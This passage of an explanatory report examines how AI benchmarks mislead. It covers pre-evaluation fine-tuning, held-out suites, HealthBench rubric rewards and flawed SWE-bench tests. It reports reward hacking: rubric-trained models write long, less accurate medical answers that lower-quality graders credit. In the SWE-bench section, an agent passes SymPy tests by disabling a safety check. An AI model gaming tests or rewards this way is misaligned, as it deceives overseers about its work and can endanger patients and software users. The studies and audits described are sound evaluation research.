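Fine-tuning itself might have made the models more alike. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted new text from Wikipedia, StackExchange and arXiv before any fine-tuning. For models without earlier instruction training, the ranking on this measure agreed well with their benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78, so fine-tuning seems to reveal a difference that was already there. That difference is largely one of general strength, which rises with pretraining computation. A single underlying factor accounts for 86% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning, compared with 70% before. The method might be less helpful for choosing between two models of similar strength.

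It also differs from an ordinary benchmark in measuring what Zhang and colleagues call "potential", meaning how good a model could become after adaptation. A hospital needs to know this if it plans to fine-tune a model on its own records, but the ordinary score is the relevant one if it wants to use the model as it is.

The method is also limited because many benchmarks have no training set. The choice of training data can change the result too. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on 500 problems varied by over 16%, depending on the dataset.

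Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs only one example with an answer. The model first practises on that example with reinforcement learning. It then attempts each of the benchmark's questions many times, without seeing the correct answers, and earns a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often. Models that practised on half of the questions did almost equally well on the other half, which suggests that the method does more than train them on specific test questions.

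Wang and Heckel gave the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several models that other researchers had fine-tuned from it. According to the original papers, the fine-tuned models beat the base model by an average of 27 points, but the gap nearly vanished after this shared training. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. The shared training may instead have taught the base model to reason better, but that would mean a model can learn most of what the fine-tuning taught from a single worked example and its own guesses. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models kept their lead, which suggests that they learned something from a much stronger model's answers that the shared training couldn't teach.

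Giving every model the same practice before testing might also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarking as a game between developers who can tune their models for the test. It proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, which means that at least one developer could always do better by changing its own strategy alone. If the evaluator tunes every model before testing it, under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality.

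### Keeping some tests out of sight

A developer can't fine-tune every competitor's model each time it makes a decision about data. An easier precaution is to divide the benchmarks into a development suite, which guides decisions, and an unseen suite, which nobody looks at until the end. Ai2, the American research institute behind Olmo, does this for its open models.

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) split their benchmarks into a development suite and an unseen suite to evaluate fine-tuning recipes that they applied to Meta's Llama 3.1. They paired tests by skill. For mathematics, GSM8K and a harder benchmark were in the development suite, while DeepMind Mathematics was in the unseen one. For general knowledge, they used MMLU during development and kept its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, for the end. They had no unseen safety test, so they couldn't check in the same way whether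 they had overfitted to their safety benchmarks.

On the development suite, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 averaged 76.2, compared with 74.1 for Meta's own fine-tuned version of the same base model. That average probably overstates Tülu 3's ability slightly, because those tests guided its training recipe.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used a development suite of 43 tasks for pretraining, over four times as many as for the previous version. They held out four more benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, DeepMind Mathematics, a coding test called LBPP, and a set of reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard.

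For the previous version, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that gains on the development tests "largely translate" to the unseen ones, which is good evidence that the team hadn't merely fitted its recipe to particular benchmarks. It is weaker evidence that the team hadn't prepared the model for a type of test, because MMLU-Pro, one of the unseen tests, is also multiple-choice, and a model that has practised lettered questions will probably do better on both sets. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that training on the test task also affects comparisons on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. The 39 benchmarks in the BETR study were a tougher check because they included skills that the ten targets barely covered.

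A test that one project keeps unseen may also guide development in another. Ai2 included BIG-Bench Hard in the development suite for Tülu 3, a year before holding it out for Olmo 3. When Mizrahi and colleagues tried DeepMind Mathematics as a target for BETR, the average on their ten benchmarks rose from 56.0 to 60.4. The OLMo 2 team acknowledges that it can't know whether other developers tuned their models on the tasks it kept unseen, so comparisons on these tasks could favour those developers' models.

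### When matching spoils the comparison

Choosing pretraining data to match a benchmark is a reasonable way to train a model when the benchmark represents what users want and the developer discloses the matching. WebQuestions, one of BETR's ten benchmarks, contains short factual questions of the kind people type into a search engine. In a smaller training run, choosing data to match WebQuestions alone raised the score from 19.8% to 27.6%. A company building a tool to answer such questions should welcome this. The test questions were new to the model, so the score is a fair estimate of how well it answers questions of this kind.

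The same model averaged 53.8% across all ten benchmarks, while a model trained on unfiltered text averaged 56.0%. If the filtered model's developer had published only the WebQuestions score to show that filtering this way was a better way to choose training data, readers would have been misled.

A comparison can also mislead when every score is accurate. Suppose two companies build models, and only one chooses pretraining data to match WebQuestions. The higher score correctly identifies the better model for that task today, but it is weak evidence of which company has the better training method, or which model would be better after a customer fine-tuned both. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) classes the deliberate use of a benchmark's datasets in training as manipulation of the leaderboard. That strict view makes sense for a leaderboard presented as a general ranking of models.

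Disclosure would help readers tell these cases apart. The OLMo 2 team wants developers to state in their technical reports which tests guided their decisions and which they kept unseen. This takes very little effort, but it relies on developers being honest about tests they consulted only informally. Someone choosing between closed models can't check such a statement, so their best option is probably to write new questions about the work they need done.

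## HealthBench: physicians' criteria as a specification and a reward

Developers can optimise a model for a benchmark through their choice of pretraining data, without grading anything the model writes. Reinforcement learning requires a grade for every answer. Grading is straightforward when the right answer is an integer, as in DAPO, but a program can't use exact match to check advice for a parent about a feverish baby.

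HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, avoids this by giving each question its own list of criteria. HLTH (2025) describes 5,000 conversations in which the model must answer the last message from a patient or clinician. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries, who wrote 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* lists the qualities the criteria cover: accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions.

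Researchers now use criteria like these as training rewards. Two 2026 studies found that this can raise a model's rubric score while making its answers worse by other standards, but their explanations conflict.

### Two criteria for a feverish baby

One HealthBench user writes only "My baby has a fever." *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the two physician-written criteria for the reply, worth 5 points each. The first requires the reply to recommend care with enough urgency, without unduly alarming the parent or burying the referral in "overly verbose, unclear, or indirect" text. The second requires it either to ask for the missing facts that determine whether this is an emergency, or to give advice for each likely situation.

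A short reply that asks for the baby's age and temperature and tells the parent when to go to hospital could meet both criteria. Neither covers medicine doses, so a reply could recommend a dangerous dose and still get full marks on them.

Both criteria belong to HealthBench Consensus, a subset of 3,671 conversations. According to AiNews, OpenAI kept a criterion for a conversation only if a majority of physicians agreed it was appropriate there. The subset reuses 34 criteria across many conversations, whereas most of HealthBench's criteria apply to only one. Some of these single-conversation criteria are as specific as describing the common features of venous dermatitis. Others deduct points, for example for listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal.

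The score for one reply is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of points for the criteria met}}{\text{sum of all positive points}}$$

When a reply makes an error that carries negative points, those points are subtracted from the numerator. Suppose a rubric has two positive criteria worth 5 points each and a 4-point penalty for a false claim. A reply that meets both positive criteria but makes the false claim scores (5 + 5 − 4)/10, or 60%. The benchmark score is the average of these scores over all conversations.

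Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model to sort HealthBench's criteria by what they check. About 76% of the weight is for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear layout, and about 23% is for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Doctors can list what a good answer should mention more easily than every way it might mislead, so HealthBench has a milder form of the imbalance in the shop's test set, where everyone deserved a refund. Some criteria are also hard to apply. For example, "Non-health professionals in this context have low health literacy" describes the readers, so the grader has to work out what the reply should do about it.

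OpenAI used its model GPT-4.1 as the grader and checked it against physicians who had judged the same replies. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, the average physician scored 0.65 for agreement with the others, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.71. The grader was therefore about as reliable as a physician, but physicians disagreed with each other fairly often. OrthoAtlanta's *OpenAI Releases HealthBench Dataset to Test AI in Health Care* repeats a warning that Girish Nadkarni, who heads AI at the Icahn School of Medicine, gave at the launch: a model grader "may hide errors shared by both model and grader".

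Physicians didn't do well on HealthBench. In comparisons from September 2024, replies they wrote without AI scored lower than both the models' replies and model replies that physicians had edited. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored physicians even without physician edits. The models may have given better advice, but a rubric that mostly rewards content also favours longer replies, which busy physicians are probably unwilling to write.

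### From a score to a reward

Training on a rubric works much like DAPO's training on integers, except that a grader model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the weighted sum of the marks is the reward. Gunjal and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards*, an early paper on the method, calls this "explicit aggregation" and compares it with "implicit aggregation", in which the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one overall mark.

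HealthBench is small for a training set, and anyone who trained on it could no longer use it as a test. Both studies instead took their medical training questions from RubricHub, a collection in which language models wrote long rubrics of roughly 30 criteria per question. Although the models weren't trained on HealthBench's own questions, they were trained to earn points from lists of medical criteria, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would call training on the test task.

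The method raises HealthBench scores by enough for a developer to advertise the gain. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score of a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 rose from 26.6 to 32.1, and that of an 8-billion-parameter version rose from about 31 to 36. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI raised the score of an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 21.4 to 31.9.

### A grader that gives credit too easily

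That last result came from training with a good grader. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a worse one, since cheap graders are common in practice. They ran the same medical training twice, changing only the grader. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive OpenAI model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI.

The weak and strong graders were each compared with a panel of three models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On answers from the untrained model, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong one on 92%. The weak grader wrongly gave credit on 10% of criteria, twice as often as the strong one.

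Even a 10% error rate can matter in reinforcement learning, because training reinforces whatever earns reward, including responses credited by mistake. Every 25 training steps, the team measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. These figures are conservative, because a criterion counted as wrongly credited only if all three models rejected it.

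The weak grader's reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off, so the model was still finding answers that only the weak grader credited. The share of wrong credits therefore didn't rise simply because the model ran out of real improvements to make. Models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters followed the same pattern. The panel scored them higher than the 7-billion model, but their share of wrong credits also rose by about 25 points.

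HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as grader, provided a check from outside the training set:

| Training step | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

Under the weak grader, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports a quarter, but its own scores work out to 19%.) The first 200 steps did improve the model, and a developer who stopped there would have kept most of the benefit. But the training reward was still rising at the end, so it gave no reason to stop.

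Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 wrong credits from these runs and a matching pair in science, and found three kinds of mistake in similar proportions. The grader accepted part of a requirement as the whole, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a statement on the right subject that wasn't the required claim. For example, if a criterion required both advice to see a doctor today and a reason for the urgency, the grader might give full points for the advice alone. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the mix of the three kinds was nearly the same for both. This lends some support to Nadkarni's worry about shared errors, which could extend to the panel.

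Consulting three expensive models throughout training isn't practical for everyone, so the team also looked for a warning sign that needs no grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. As training teaches the model what rubrics usually require, the two likelihoods move closer together. In the weak medical run they were closest at about step 250, around the time the panel's score stopped improving. In all four runs, the likelihoods were closest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

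In the same experiment, the untrained model's answers earned about 75% from the panel when it could see the rubric. When it couldn't, training with the weak grader never raised its score above 38%. The model could already write most of what the rubrics required, but it had to learn to guess what they would require.

### What a better grader can't fix

Even a perfect grader checks only what is in the rubric. To separate this problem from the grader's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the model trained in the strong-grader run with those from the untrained model. The three panel models judged each pair of answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it.

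With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 86% of questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Longer answers contained more claims, and some of the extra claims were false. The training rubrics favoured longer answers because about 90% of their weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for including something. The trained model met 42.5% of those criteria, up from 27.6%. On criteria about avoiding errors and unwanted content, it fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

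The label "rubric-free" is slightly inaccurate for the second set of judgements, because the instructions told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. A patient who wanted every possibility laid out might have preferred the long list. Still, all three judges reported a drop in correctness, which is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

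On HealthBench's own questions the disagreement was milder. Leaving out ties, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on about 68% of questions, and judges without it preferred the untrained one on about 57%. The paper suggests that this fits HealthBench's better balance between rewards and penalties. But that balance can't explain the 57%, which comes from the same trained model and from judges who never saw HealthBench's criteria. A likelier reason is that answers to HealthBench questions grew to only 1.7 times their original length, whereas answers to the other questions nearly tripled in length.

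In medicine, stronger grading roughly halved the fall in overall quality seen with the weak grader. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the rest comes from what the rubrics leave out. They ran each training set-up only once, so some of the difference between runs could be luck.

### One referral against ten easy points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up the rubric's points. For example, in a rubric for a patient who needs an ambulance, telling them to call one might be worth 10 points, while ten easy items, such as a reminder to note when the symptoms began, might be worth 3 points each, for a total of 40.

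A reply that contains only the referral gets 10 of 40 points, or 25%. A reply with all ten easy items but no referral gets 30 of 40, or 75%. The second reply might lead to the patient's death, yet it gets three times the reward, even though no criterion is missing and the grader has made no mistake.

If the rubric groups the referral with four of the easy items and awards the group's 22 points only to replies that meet all five, the reply without the referral falls to 18/40, or 45%. The reply with only the referral falls to zero because it lacks the other four items. Grouping therefore works only if the items belong together. If the other four are where to go, what to say on the phone, what to do while waiting and what to avoid, a reply with just the referral and these four items scores 55% and beats the long reply that omits the referral. But if one of the four is a reminder to drink water,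 a reply that would have saved the patient loses all 22 points for leaving it out.

Grouping also changes what the model gains from small improvements, which is what reinforcement learning responds to. Let pᵢ be the chance that a reply meets criterion i, and suppose the chances are independent. With simple addition, raising pᵢ by one percentage point raises the expected score by that criterion's share of the total weight, in hundredths of a point. With grouping, the rate is

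$$\frac{\partial E[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{\text{weight of the group}}{\text{total weight}} \times \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

where the product runs over the other criteria in the group. Suppose the model gives the referral 10% of the time and each of its four companions 90% of the time. One more percentage point on the referral used to add 0.25 points to the expected score, and now adds 0.36. One more on a companion used to add 0.075 and now adds 0.04. The model has more to gain from the referral, and less from improving the parts it already does well.

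Before any training, the researchers tested the same incentive on real rubrics by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measuring how the reward changed. With simple addition, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, which is no more than a harmless paraphrase might change it. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it at all. Grouping the criteria removed the reward for merely naming items, but deleting the key advice still lowered the reward by only 0.8 points, probably because most of the groups had already failed before the deletion.

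### Higher coverage, worse answers

The researchers then trained Qwen3 with each kind of reward and scored the results in two ways. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on the criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria, including those for the feverish baby. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both, and no clinician read the answers. Measured against physicians' past judgements, the model is slightly less reliable than the average doctor, at 0.62 compared with 0.65.

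These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs for every trained version:

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Criteria grouped, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten, with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
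| One overall mark for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |

With simple addition, coverage rose by 5.5 points but appropriateness fell by 28.1. Appropriateness also fell in the larger model, from about 62 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the training, saving the model at intervals, they found that most of the fall happened within the first 50 of 300 steps.

The parent of the feverish baby now got a reply of 10,890 characters, which failed both criteria. In another case, advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. A grader checking whether the reply mentions an ambulance would correctly pass it, but a frightened person reading it on a phone might stop before reaching that advice.

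The full method, called ProRubric, has a language model sort each rubric into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a short paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause naming an error, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points whatever else the reply contains. The method raised both scores compared with simple addition. The reply about the baby shrank to 5,277 characters and met both criteria. But 36.8 is far below the untrained model's 54.1. Points from different groups are still added together, so extra material still raises the score, and the average reply remained more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

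The grouping may not be what helped most, because asking the grader for one overall mark, with no groups or rewriting, worked almost exactly as well. In all the successful versions, no single criterion is rewarded separately. In science, however, the overall mark recovered little of the loss, while the rewritten groups recovered most of it.

Halving the maximum length made replies 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, so the model seems to have produced the same kind of replies in fewer words.

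The size of the collapse also depends heavily on the grader. Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training grader, measured a fall in appropriateness of 8 points instead of 28. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked the models in a similar order to DeepSeek but gave the untrained model only 33.7. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its measured size. The grader most similar to the training grader measured the smallest fall, which matters because a developer might well use the same grader for training and evaluation.

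The untrained model doesn't give good medical answers either. It met the consensus criteria more often partly because it wrote short, cautious replies that left out most of what the specific criteria required. When judges compared whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model to the additive one in 66% of the pairs it decided, and Luna did so in 94%. Between the untrained model and the ProRubric model, DeepSeek usually preferred the ProRubric model, while Luna usually preferred the untrained one.

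### Missing criteria or bad addition?

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces it to how the rubrics add up points. One experiment in the later paper tests the two explanations against each other. The researchers added one criterion to every training rubric, requiring the reply to answer what the user asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking.

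With simple addition, this one criterion raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2. Grouping the original criteria had raised it to 34.9. Each remedy recovers about a third of the loss, so the evidence favours neither explanation. Combining the new criterion with ProRubric gave 43.1 for appropriateness and 35.3 for coverage. The researchers don't count the extra criterion as part of their method because it nearly duplicates what the consensus criteria check, which is a fair reason for caution about its score. But it still makes sense for a developer who wants appropriate answers to include such a criterion.

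Some of the remaining 11 points of the loss may come from the amount of optimisation. The researchers tried a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which restrains any kind of training. Combined with ProRubric, a moderate penalty produced a model with appropriateness of 48.0 and coverage of 30.5. This avoided most of the harm but gave up most of the gain in coverage.

Supervised fine-tuning on answers chosen with the rubrics worked better than training with any of the rewards. RubricHub supplies these answers, each the best of six according to its rubric. After fine-tuning on them, Qwen3 scored 35.1 on HealthBench and 66.3 on appropriateness, above the untrained model on both. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the answers may come from a stronger model that would write better ones even without rubric selection. The fine-tuned model also got worse at some other tests,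 losing 5.7 points on a medical exam. Even so, picking the best of six finished answers optimises for a rubric far less strongly than 300 rounds of reward.

Of the four fields the researchers tried, simple addition did worst in medicine, where it lowered scores on a common set of quality criteria by 29 points. It lowered them by 11 in science and 7 in general dialogue, but raised them by 16 in creative and other writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. Medical rubrics are unusually easy to satisfy by naming things, whereas a science criterion might require deriving an energy threshold, which a response can't do just by mentioning the threshold.

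### Charging for length

OpenAI has since begun adjusting HealthBench scores for answer length. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) acknowledges that longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, and that developers could inflate scores this way without making a model more useful. OpenAI ran several models at different verbosity settings to estimate how much extra length raised scores. It now deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

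GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters. The excess of 2,222 costs it 2,222/500 × 2.99, or 13.3 points, which turns the best raw score among these models into the worst adjusted one:

| Model | Average length | HealthBench, raw | HealthBench, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
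| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

None of the four later models did better than GPT-5 on the adjusted score, although the raw scores rose with GPT-5.1 and then fell.

At this rate, the additive version of Qwen3, whose replies average 11,700 characters, would lose 58 points and score well below zero. The untrained model would still score about 21. OpenAI estimated the rate from its own models, so it may not hold for replies this long. Still, the adjustment would at least have alerted a developer who looked only at HealthBench.

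The length adjustment changes the score but not the criteria. A model loses no points for burying the advice to call an ambulance in the middle of a 2,000-character reply. The halved-length experiment also gives reason to doubt that training on the adjusted score would make a model's replies more appropriate, and the adjustment creates an incentive to write shorter ones. In LLMReference's *HealthBench* table, a GPT-5.6 preview model's raw score of 55.6 rose to 57.0 because its answers averaged 1,764 characters. Taken literally, the formula gives an empty reply 12 points, minus any deductions for what it fails to mention.

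The penalty on HealthBench Consensus is only 0.20 points per 500 characters, so length barely affects those scores. But the five OpenAI models all score between 94 and 97, so large models have little room to improve on the criteria that best exposed the problem in a small model.

### Tests for clinicians, and clinicians as testers

In April 2026 OpenAI also introduced HealthBench Professional, which tests models on the kinds of work clinicians bring to them. OpenAI's newer models do improve on this test. After the adjustment for length, GPT-5 scores 46.2, GPT-5.4 48.1 and GPT-5.5 51.8. Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI products, lists higher scores for two later releases, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 63.4. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9, and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 56.6.

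These scores still depend on rubrics and a grader. Asking doctors to compare whole answers is a more independent check, and OpenAI did this for GPT-5.5 Instant, the version available to free users. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), one group of physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then reviewed 3,500 responses from doctors and models. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and older models, and found that it missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for context when needed.

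OpenAI tested its own product, and the comparison covered only written replies, which are one part of a doctor's work. The result is still better evidence that the models have improved than a rubric score is, because doctors judged the answers and could object to faults that no rubric listed.

The same doctors' network has reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and its feedback becomes new rubrics. OpenAI describes the rubrics as tools for measuring its models and doesn't say whether it also uses any of them as training rewards.

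## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro: coding benchmarks as release targets

SWE-bench tests whether AI agents can fix bugs in real software, and one version of it became a standard entry in announcements of new models. It scores fixes by running the code against tests, which are an incomplete and sometimes misleading description of correct software. These automatic checks make software look easier to grade than medical advice, which needs a rubric whose contents people can dispute.

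### From bug report to task

Somebody reported that one of the date forms in Django, a framework for building websites, crashed when a request contained an extremely large year. A developer fixed the crash and added tests to confirm the fix. In the benchmark task based on this bug, the agent gets the text of the bug report and the code as it stood just before the fix, and edits the code without seeing the tests. The grader then adds the developer's tests and runs them.

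*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 such tasks, selected from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects. Each task comes from a pull request that the project accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that made at least one failing test pass. An agent must pass those tests and a larger set, typically about 50, that check that the rest of the software still works. The average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the average original fix changes 33 of them.

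### Tests written for one fix

The developer who fixed the date form only needed tests that suited that fix. According to the bug report, the form shouldn't crash, but the hidden test also requires it to return exactly "0-0-0" for an impossibly large date. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a reasonable fix could return whatever the user had entered, as the form already does with other invalid dates. That fix would stop the crash but still fail the task.

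Other tests accept fixes that don't work. SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, wrongly reported an error about imaginary coordinates when someone created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation turned off. One agent disabled the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but SymPy would now accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

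Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found that some patches (code changes) from three leading agents passed SWE-bench's tests but were wrong. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developer edited. When they ran each project's full test suite, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model look for inputs on which a patch and the original fix behaved differently, and it found such inputs for 29.6% of the passing patches. In a sample of 77 of these patches, they judged 28.6% definitely wrong. They estimate that the weak tests raised the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points.

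Strict tests lower scores and weak tests raise them, so an average score might be roughly right. It would still be a flawed target for a model developer, because strict tests reward a model for reproducing the original programmer's choices and weak tests reward it for making a symptom go away.

### The human-checked 500

The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench. By August 2024 the best agents solved 20%. OpenAI wanted to use the benchmark to track how well its models could work without supervision, but it found that some tasks were nearly impossible. In one, the code had to issue a warning in the exact words that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

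OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers checked 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them raised a serious objection. The reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid fixes and 38.3% for vague descriptions. After removing 68.3% of the tasks, OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified.

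GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The Verified tasks were easier on average, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so removing unfair tasks probably helped. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen material from the benchmark, because all of it came from public projects.

Verified scores became a standard figure to report at model launches. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported its score as 80%. These figures weren't always comparable. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, GPT-5's score covered 477 of the 500 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's covered 489, because developers often left out tasks that wouldn't run reliably on their systems. A model that solves 75% of 477 tasks would score 71.6% if the other 23 counted as failures. That 3.4-point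 difference is more than half of the 6-point rise in the best score, from 74.9% to 80.9%, over the six months to February 2026.

### Why the scores slowed down

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the tasks themselves caused this slowdown. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts. They found that at least 59.4% of these tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

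In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of the original code. For example, the tests for one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python programs, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the bug report, so a working fix that uses a different name fails before any test has run. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the task description left out. For example, a SymPy developer fixed three faults in one function at once, and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one.

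The flawed share of 138 tasks comes to 82. If the other 418 tasks in Verified are fair, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score

$$\frac{500 - 82}{500} = 83.6\%$$

The best score at the time was less than 3 points below this, so models had few fair tasks left to solve. They could have kept improving at fixing software while their scores barely moved.

But 83.6% isn't a strict ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and if all 31 counted towards its score of 80%, they contributed 6.2 percentage points. One of them needs a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning named the setting and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. A developer who reads Django's release notes might know that too, so this example is weak evidence that the model had memorised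 the answer.

OpenAI found clearer signs of contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, in conversations of up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced an original fix or very specific details of one. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced the bug report and the fix for a fault in how Django checks usernames. The audit shows that all three models had been exposed to some of the benchmark, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores. OpenAI's conclusion that gains on Verified "increasingly reflect" exposure to the benchmark is therefore plausible but unquantified.

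OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, but others continued. Agentpedia lists a later score of 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If OpenAI's count of 82 flawed tasks is right, Fable must have passed at least 57 of them.

### A successor with longer instructions

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had designed to avoid both problems. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, collected 1,865 tasks and published 731. They took the public tasks from projects whose licences discourage companies from using the code in commercial products, hoping that this would also keep the code out of training data. Another 276 tasks use private code bought from startups, and Scale AI keeps the remaining 858 secret so that it can check for overfitting later. The tasks are also much bigger than those in Verified, with original solutions averaging 107 lines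 across four files.

To make the tests fairer, people added a list of requirements to each task and any function names that the tests expect. An agent would then have been told about `get_annotation`. But the task no longer resembles an ordinary bug report. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks measure whether a model can implement a detailed request, not whether it can interpret a vague one.

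The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Part of the rise may come from how people ran the models. Deng and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025, at 43.6%.

OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision on each, judging 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026, less than five months after OpenAI made the recommendation.

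Other audits give different totals because they count different things. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent review of the whole public set, classed 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. Aggarwal and Hu used two language models as judges to find tasks whose tests would reject some reasonable fix. They flagged 35% of SWE-Bench Pro and 23% of Verified, even though OpenAI's developers had already screened Verified for this fault. On tasks that earlier human audits had labelled, the judges flagged 89% of the bad ones and 4% of the good ones.

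### How a score can exceed the share of sound tasks

A score of 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 tasks, seems oddly high if 30% of the tasks are broken. The model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks if the agents' count of 531 sound tasks is right, and at least 105 if the engineers' count of 482 is right.

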